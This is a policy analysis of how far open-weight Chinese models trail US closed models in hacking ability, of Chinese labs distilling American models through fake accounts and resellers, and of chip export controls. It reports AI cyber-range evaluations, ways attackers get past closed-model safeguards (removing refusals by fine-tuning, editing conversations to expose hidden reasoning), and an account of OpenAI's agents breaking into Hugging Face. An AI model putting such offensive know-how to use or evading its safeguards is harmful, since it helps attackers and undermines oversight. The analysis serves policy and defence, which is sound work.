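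AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks test particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 call for one to three years of security experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten.

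At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, so two governments' evaluators found a lag of about four months using largely different tests.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network, and each run ends after 100 million tokens.

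On this range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when new. V4 Pro's lag here was therefore at least seven months, so AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months slightly understates it.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The difference would hardly matter to an attacker. GLM-5.2 would have been about four months behind for an attacker who wanted help with one part of an intrusion, and nearly seven months behind for one who wanted a model to run all of it.

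The lag had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In November 2025, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, only modestly better at hacking than DeepSeek V3.1. Chinese developers evidently improved a lot over the next seven months.

A lag of a few months can still mean a considerable difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the best closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long as models that trail by L months can, which is 1.8 times as long for a four-month lag and 2.8 times as long for a seven-month lag. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then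 exceeded this trend.

AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps those two models made in April. It tested only hacking and said nobody should draw conclusions about other capabilities from the result.

### Kimi K3 against the best closed models

Kimi K3 gave an early indication of whether open-weight models could reproduce those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the deadline for publishing its weights. The table gives the main results.

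| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws through which the model ran code of its choice | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the closed models' average ExploitBench score. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) notes that the American models included in that average are unnamed.

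ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. For each of the 41 Chrome flaws, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the browser's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it. The test checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the vulnerable code and crashing the engine up to running any code the attacker wants. The score is the share of these achievements the model reaches across all 41 flaws. Kimi K3's 32% came from the less advanced achievements. Since the patch shows the model where the flaw is, ExploitBench barely measures the ability to find unknown flaws, which was half of what worried Commerce.

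A comparison with GPT-5.5 puts Kimi K3 more than three months behind at writing exploits, though the institutes didn't convert its results into months themselves. CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on ExploitBench two weeks before the joint assessment. Kimi K3 scored lower, even though it had matched GPT-5.5 in general ability on the Progress Index, and GPT-5.5 came out about three months before Kimi K3's weights were due. The two sets of scores aren't exactly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored about three points higher in the joint assessment than in CAISI's earlier one. Correcting for that would put Kimi K3 slightly further behind.

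Kimi K3 still clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could test, so they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wide margin of error.

The Last Ones is also easier than most real targets. It has no defenders or defensive software, models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the completed run doesn't show how reliably Kimi K3 could attack real corporate networks. The institutes conclude more narrowly that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone gives it initial access.

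### First success and equal reliability

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a result AISI reported in April 2026. Kimi K3 completed it in July. The lag between first successes was about three months, even when measured from Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use.

The lag in reliability is longer. By July the best closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten runs, while Kimi K3 completed it in one, so an open-weight model still had to improve a great deal to match them. Ten runs are too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten runs about 15% of the time.

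Reliability matters less when an attacker can fail and try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance, about the same as a single attempt by the best closed models. Attempts are also cheap. AISI put the cost of a full run of The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

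A criminal who would be happy to break into any ten of a hundred badly defended companies needs only a model that succeeds occasionally. For an intelligence service targeting one well-defended ministry, the lag in reliability matters most, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and spoil the next one. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

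### Later models, up to December 2026

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, has come closer to measuring how well they find unknown flaws. In its FrontierCyber tests, models work on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks much better than GLM-5.2 but produced no verified solution on FrontierCyber. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 to 17% of the challenges at each of the easy, medium and hard levels. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but neither model solved any in the top category. Kimi K3 came out at about the same time as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the Chinese model trailed the American one at finding new flaws, by an unknown number of months.

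The next strong Chinese model was GLM-5.3, which trailed by six to seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index. Barry ranks it first among open-weight models on that index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Open-weight model | Evaluator | Test | Closest comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
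| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined hacking score | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | ExploitBench | Below GPT-5.5 | More than 3 months |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | First completion of The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | About 3 months |
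| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch's hacking index | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

On most of these measures, the lag in hacking is about the same as the general lag. Assuming six months for both would have been roughly right for ordinary hacking skills. That assumption is much less safe for the hardest skills, such as taking full control of a browser or finding new flaws in real products, where Kimi K3 had no successes in testing.

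A test by Vals, another evaluation company, is more favourable to open-weight models. Wired reported the test, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* gives the figures. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives in two simulated company networks, compared with 81% for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to approved users. In the harder scenario, which required going through one company to reach another, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21.

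If the overall figures are simple averages of the two scenarios, DeepSeek's model did slightly better in the easier one, by about 78% to 75%. But OpenAI's model would then have scored lower on the easier network than on the harder one, which suggests that the easier scenario doesn't separate strong models very well. The test is decent evidence that an open-weight model can handle much of the routine work of breaking into a simulated network, but little evidence of how well it can exploit browsers or find new flaws.

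Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. The company removed hacking-related material from the model's training and said it didn't want to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still beat its predecessor, and nobody had independently verified the results. Neither institute appears to have published an assessment of K3.1 Pro by early December 2026, so its short lag in general ability doesn't show how far it trails in hacking.

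Closed models had advanced again by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately built route through it. Both models in the title solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, and they faced no human defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168.

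AISI's results cover only OpenAI's models, so they include no open-weight score for comparison. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, used AISI's work to estimate that open-weight models generally trail by four to six months. He therefore expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. His forecast is reasonable, but it depends on open-weight developers matching a sudden jump as quickly as they have matched gradual progress. There is some reason to doubt this, because Kimi K3, three months after Mythos Preview, failed to run code through any of the 41 browser flaws.

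### Guarded closed models and unguarded open ones

The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the joint assessment overstates how much cyberattack capability an ordinary customer would lose if access to a closed model were restricted. With the safeguards on, that customer gets considerably less than the 76% score on ExploitBench suggests.

How much a closed model's safeguards limit attackers depends on the developer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests of attempts to get round its safeguards against hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also refuses more kinds of request from accounts it considers risky, and watches them more closely. An attacker can keep trying, but the developer has a record of each attempt and can close the account.

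Developers of open-weight models lose these options when they publish the weights, and fine-tuning can remove any refusals they trained in. Even unmodified, the Chinese models had weak safeguards in the tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that didn't state one. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

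A weaker open-weight model can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one. If a closed model could write a complete exploit but its classifier blocks the answer, the attacker is better off with a downloaded model that gets only halfway. For that attacker, the lag is effectively zero, and cutting off foreign access to the closed model would mainly hurt foreign defenders.

Some attackers do better than this. The people behind GTG-1002 got a guarded closed model to do most of their work. Restricting access helps most when safeguards fail, because working safeguards already keep attackers from getting the full four to seven months' advantage. Commerce believed it faced such a failure in June.

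Moonshot's approach with K3.1 Pro may last longer than trained refusals, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. But a state with its own hackers and computing power could train some of that knowledge into the model, and Moonshot would have no way to stop it.

Defenders also benefit from a model that doesn't refuse their requests. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such defences can stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, thinks that is overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

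### Biology

Much less is known about the lag in biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 and American models sensitive biological questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them and gave more relevant detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards in biology, but not how capable it is.

GLM-5.2's score on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology questions, suggests that it is close to the American models in textbook knowledge. Helping someone carry out dangerous laboratory work takes more than such knowledge. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, now exceed it by up to 60%, and are increasingly able to give support in the laboratory in real time. These figures are for the strongest models and don't show when an open-weight model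 reached the same level.

None of these results gives a biological lag in months, and AISI's warning means the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking can't be applied to biology. Before restricting a closed model because of biological risks, a government would need to test the open-weight alternatives on the same biological tasks, with people who can judge whether the answers are right.

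## Whether access can be kept from Chinese developers, and whether that slows them

Restricting access to American models would put Chinese developers further behind only if the restriction kept them out and they depended on what they learned from those models. Most of the evidence on both points comes from American AI companies, which have a commercial interest in stopping their rivals.

### Bans, false accounts and resellers

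Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to The Hacker News (2026), and since September 2025 it has also refused companies with Chinese majority owners. It can also ask users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Accounts that fail are banned, but most customers are never checked, so an account that looks ordinary may avoid the check.

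Chinese developers can easily get around these barriers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial resellers that sell access through large numbers of false accounts. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed Chinese developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A Chinese laboratory therefore needs no account of its own, and the reseller replaces any account that Anthropic bans. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

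Anthropic has published the number of exchanges (a request and Claude's reply) for most of the companies it accuses. The first three rows make up its February 2026 accusation, which covered about 24,000 accounts, and the rest come from its September report.

| Company | Period | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
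| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The Alibaba figure grew after June. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told senators that month about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges since April. Either the traffic rose sharply over the summer or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed.

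The counts overstate how much training data the companies collected. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own models'. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, but claims only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of them. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already extracted. If the accusation about relaying is true, some tests of Chinese models through their developers' hosted services may have measured Claude. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't have this problem, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself.

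OpenAI has made similar accusations. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the House in writing in February that DeepSeek was persistently trying to distil leading American models. OpenAI traced most of the hostile activity it saw to China and a little to Russia. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users. OpenAI said people linked to Moonshot were behind a core group of those users.

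The US government supports the companies' account. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematic distillation since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies called the Chinese government "likely" aware of the campaigns but stopped short of saying it directed them. The advisory isn't fully independent evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed hard for the investigation, as Caixin Global notes.

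Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. International Business Times UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would settle the matter.

Still, Chinese developers probably got past the bans. Two competing American companies and three agencies describe much the same traffic, and Moonshot's denial covers only how it built its models, leaving open whether its staff used Claude. How much the developers learned is much less certain, because an American company sees the requests but usually not what a rival does with the answers. Anthropic claims to have seen more in one case, where it says SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to write its distillation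 software and monitor training runs.

Small, vetted releases seem to have protected models better against distillation. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it opened to the public. But Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so once Anthropic released Fable 5, limiting Mythos 5 to a few partners no longer protected everything that other developers could learn from that model.

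### Countries, owners and citizens

A ban on a country is the easiest kind to run. The developer can automatically compare an account's apparent location, billing address and phone number with a list, and it serves everyone else by default. A ban based on ownership takes more work, because someone has to find out who controls each business customer. Owners can also hide, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing by running a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent.

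Nationality is even harder to check, because nothing about an account reveals it. The June order required Anthropic to shut out everyone who couldn't show that they were American or a permanent resident, which is more than 95 per cent of the world's population, rather than just people in a few places. That means collecting documents from every customer it wants to keep, including those it has no reason to suspect. A passport scan also checks only the person who opens the account, and someone else may be using it a month later.

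Even a perfect nationality check wouldn't keep Claude's answers out of China. Some resellers and routing services save their users' conversations and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts. An American user who passes every check can therefore unknowingly supply training data to a Chinese lab.

The June order also restricted the wrong models for keeping access from Chinese developers. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Z.ai's targeted Opus 4.8, all three of which stayed on sale throughout.

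Moonshot may be a partial exception. According to Caixin Global, the three agencies allege that it extracted significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, although Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's traffic as going overwhelmingly to Opus. Fable 5 was available for three days before the order and for about two weeks between its return and Kimi K3's launch on 16 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot got useful data in less than three weeks of access, and a restriction that begins after release may come too late, however well the developer enforces it.

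### How distillation transfers ability

Distillation involves a stronger model, the teacher, and a weaker one, the student. A developer that can only reach the teacher over the internet would typically proceed like this:

1. It collects tasks, such as programming problems or questions from its own customers.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies, along with any reasoning it can see.
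3. It discards poor replies, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the replies it kept, one token at a time.

In the last step, training minimises the quantity

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | task, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the teacher's t-th token and p is the probability the student gave it, having seen the task and the tokens before it. Suppose the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1. That token adds 2.3 to L, using natural logarithms. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.2. Over millions of replies, the student becomes likely to write what the teacher would have written, including on tasks that weren't in the collection.

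Strictly, distillation trains a model on the probabilities a teacher model gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Outsiders generally see only the chosen tokens, which may be why Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the popular use of "distillation" inaccurate.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a rubric. This trains the student to meet the teacher's standard for a good answer without having to copy its wording.

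Some abilities transfer much better than others. The table, from figures Epoch AI collected, shows the results of training several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on outputs from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. MATH and AIME test mathematics, and GPQA tests science.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
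| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student has less than a fifth of R1's active parameters and scores within five points of it on MATH, but 22 points lower on GPQA and 24 lower on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The students had already learned a good deal before training on R1's outputs, so their scores are not all due to distillation. Epoch also notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

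Distillation therefore works best on well-defined tasks that resemble those in the collection. Epoch warns that a distilled model may do better on particular benchmarks than in general, which would help explain why Chinese models trail by more on private tests than on public ones. Distillation also can't easily replace the trial and error through which a model learns to work in varied software environments, so a Chinese developer still has to build those environments and pay for the training.

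Anthropic makes the more worrying claim that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model gained dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either, because general reasoning helps with both. It also reports that the frontier model's safeguards did not transfer. This is plausible for hacking, which depends heavily on reasoning through code, but less clearly so for biology, given how poorly factual knowledge transfers. The finding supports Anthropic's case for tighter restrictions, so outsiders would need to repeat the experiments before anyone relied on it.

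### Why developers hide the reasoning

Leading models work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. For a long calculation, the written working might run to a thousand tokens, and a student model trained on it learns from each token what to do next. A student trained only on the final answer, say 204, learns little about how to solve the next problem.

Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't stop it, because the answer alone is still useful. The developer can have the student model attempt the problem many times and reinforce the attempts that reach the same answer, 204. This takes far more computing power than imitating the reasoning does, and Chinese developers are short of computing power.

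This protection is weakest when a model works as an agent, operating other software on the user's behalf. The user's computer must receive each command to run it, so any user can record the commands and code edits. Anthropic says tool use and programming are among the abilities Chinese developers wanted most.

Claude now gives users only a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic found people altering earlier parts of conversations to make the model reveal more, and has restricted this. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the restriction applies to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through the API, but only to new accounts on Fable 5.1 and several other models. Some honest customers also edit conversations and have to adjust their software.

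### How much of the progress came from American models

Epoch AI tentatively concluded in April 2026 that distillation is probably equivalent to a several-fold increase in computing power, but not the tenfold increase needed to match a rival with ten times as much. Olmo 3, one of its examples, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers made other improvements at the same time, so Epoch treats sixfold as the most that distillation could have contributed in that case.

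According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models, the same amount that quadrupling Chinese companies' chips would. These two estimates are roughly consistent if the US has 16 times as much computing power as China, because quadrupling China's supply would make up two of the four doublings that separate them.

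80,000 Hours also credits distillation with the difference between the 13-month lag expected from computing power alone and the actual lag. That explanation is too simple, because clever engineering and ideas from published research would also shorten the lag. Epoch doubts that either favours Chinese companies much, since American ones can use them too, but nobody has measured these contributions separately.

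DeepSeek reportedly estimates that if American companies blocked distillation completely, the lag behind their models might grow to nine months, from three to six. The estimate appears in *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, the Korean broadcaster SBS's account of an article published on 25 November by The Information, a technology news site. It comes from one anonymous source, which is weak evidence, though DeepSeek has no obvious reason to exaggerate its dependence on American models.

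If Chinese developers lost all access to the outputs of American models, their lag might eventually grow to between nine and 13 months. That would take time, because they would keep the data they had already collected and the models they had trained on it.

Chinese developers may also need little new data. Epoch reports that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1. It also reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would come to just over a billion tokens, which is weak evidence that Claude had shaped DeepSeek's models much by then. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to more than a trillion tokens, far more than the four billion needed to distil R1.

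### Government action and the dispute over a ban

On 23 April 2026, before the Trump administration restricted Fable 5, the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing foreign organisations, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He argued that distillation lets them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities.

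The State Department then asked American diplomats, in a cable, to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. On 5 June, a week before the Fable order, the White House published a memorandum directing agencies to work with companies against distillation.

The September advisory went furthest, advising American developers to detect distillation, share intelligence, and quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never find out. This is a serious problem, particularly for researchers who legitimately send a model thousands of similar questions.

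A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had lobbied against distillation instead of suing over it because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines it. Customers who distil Claude or GPT models to build a competitor usually break the terms of service, but that is a private matter between them and the developer.

A broad ban on distillation would also cover ordinary research. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face asking policymakers to distinguish legitimate distillation from unauthorised extraction, and to address extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia profits when more companies train models, and in August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, that it said it had built with distillation throughout.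 But their distinction is sound, and Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method. A rule against false accounts and unauthorised resale would cover most of the conduct Anthropic describes without having to define distillation.

### The crackdown of autumn 2026

In October Anthropic reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting about 90 to 99 per cent less data because of its new defences. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting, according to International Business Times UK. Only Anthropic can check these figures, and they can't include copying it failed to notice or transcripts sold by resellers.

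Even a large cut might leave enough exchanges to be useful. A campaign as large as Alibaba's would still collect about 15 million exchanges after a 90 per cent cut, more than MiniMax had collected by February. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million, or over 11 billion tokens at MiniMax's estimated number of tokens per exchange. The quality of the remaining exchanges matters more than their number, because a model learns much less from an exchange without the full reasoning.

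Chinese developers could also switch to distilling another company's models. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported in late October that they had turned to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the two developers had relied heavily on Astra's outputs for their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of the three companies had confirmed this. After OpenAI tightened its defences as well, many Chinese companies moved on to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

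Anthropic had described the same pattern on a smaller scale. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distill hacking skills from Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. GLM-5.3 later led the open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index. Because a developer needs only one strong model to distill from, defences at a single company mostly divert distillation to whichever leading American competitors have weaker ones.

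Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after Anthropic's crackdown had begun, and the model was still only 64 days behind on the Progress Index. Anthropic's defences may have made Moonshot's work harder, but the scores did not yet show a longer lag.

By late November, the restrictions were hurting Chinese AI companies, according to employees interviewed by The Information. In SBS's summary of the interviews, they described American models that give shallower answers to suspicious questions or pass them to a weaker model. Some believe the newest models also leave statistical fingerprints in their choice of words. Companies still have teams working on distillation, and some ask an American model to correct their own model's answers, which can help even when the reasoning is hidden. But employees said capturing a leading model's full reasoning was becoming almost impossible.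 One researcher at a large technology company said "we're finished", and that many colleagues wanted to leave AI training.

These accounts matter because they come from the people the defences are meant to stop, and they match what Anthropic says about its own success. But they are anonymous, and the researcher was describing two problems at once. Commerce's rule on rented chips had taken effect on 19 November, six days before the article appeared. If the next Chinese flagship model is late or disappointing, the cause could as easily be a shortage of computing power as a shortage of answers from American models.

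## Whether chip controls and limits on open weights can delay the substitute

Restricting access to US models loses most of its purpose once foreigners can download an equal model, so it matters whether anyone can delay the release of one. The US has tried to delay it mainly by limiting the chips Chinese developers can train on. Foreign users also need expensive machines to run the largest open-weight models, and Beijing may yet stop Chinese developers from publishing them.

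### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. Estimates of China's share differ mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's total.

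If China has an eighth of the world's computing power, the US can have at most seven times as much, so the 16-fold American advantage that 80,000 Hours reports must measure something other than total computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relays research by the Institute for Progress, describes the gap as an advantage in computing power for training. The institute puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips.

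China gets its chips in several ways, and US rules affect each differently. The smuggling estimate in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The central figure, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

| Source of computing power | Estimated size | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (ServerNews) | Licence needed above a threshold since 19 November 2026 |
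| Smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025 (Epoch AI) | Already illegal |
| Nvidia graphics cards for gaming and design | More than a million cards in 2026 (80,000 Hours) | Allowed, since they fall just under the limits |
| Nvidia H200 and similar chips | Beijing told companies to hold off buying | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| Huawei chips | Under 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Indirect, through controls on memory and chipmaking machines |

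Renting is growing fastest. It accounts for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress expects China to add.

Huawei can't easily make up a shortage, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. As the memory shortage eases, the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter more, and Epoch expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to find that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

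National totals could still mislead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the Americans, and that it already had access to enough for a training run as large as the leading American ones. China doesn't seem to have carried out such a run. The largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch figures that ChinaTalk (2026) cites, and no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 by late October 2026. CSIS may be right about China's capacity, but Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with much smaller runs.

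### H200 sales

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule in the Federal Register that lets American companies apply to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and comparable chips to China. To protect American buyers, the rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the exporter must show that the sales won't divert factory capacity from American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

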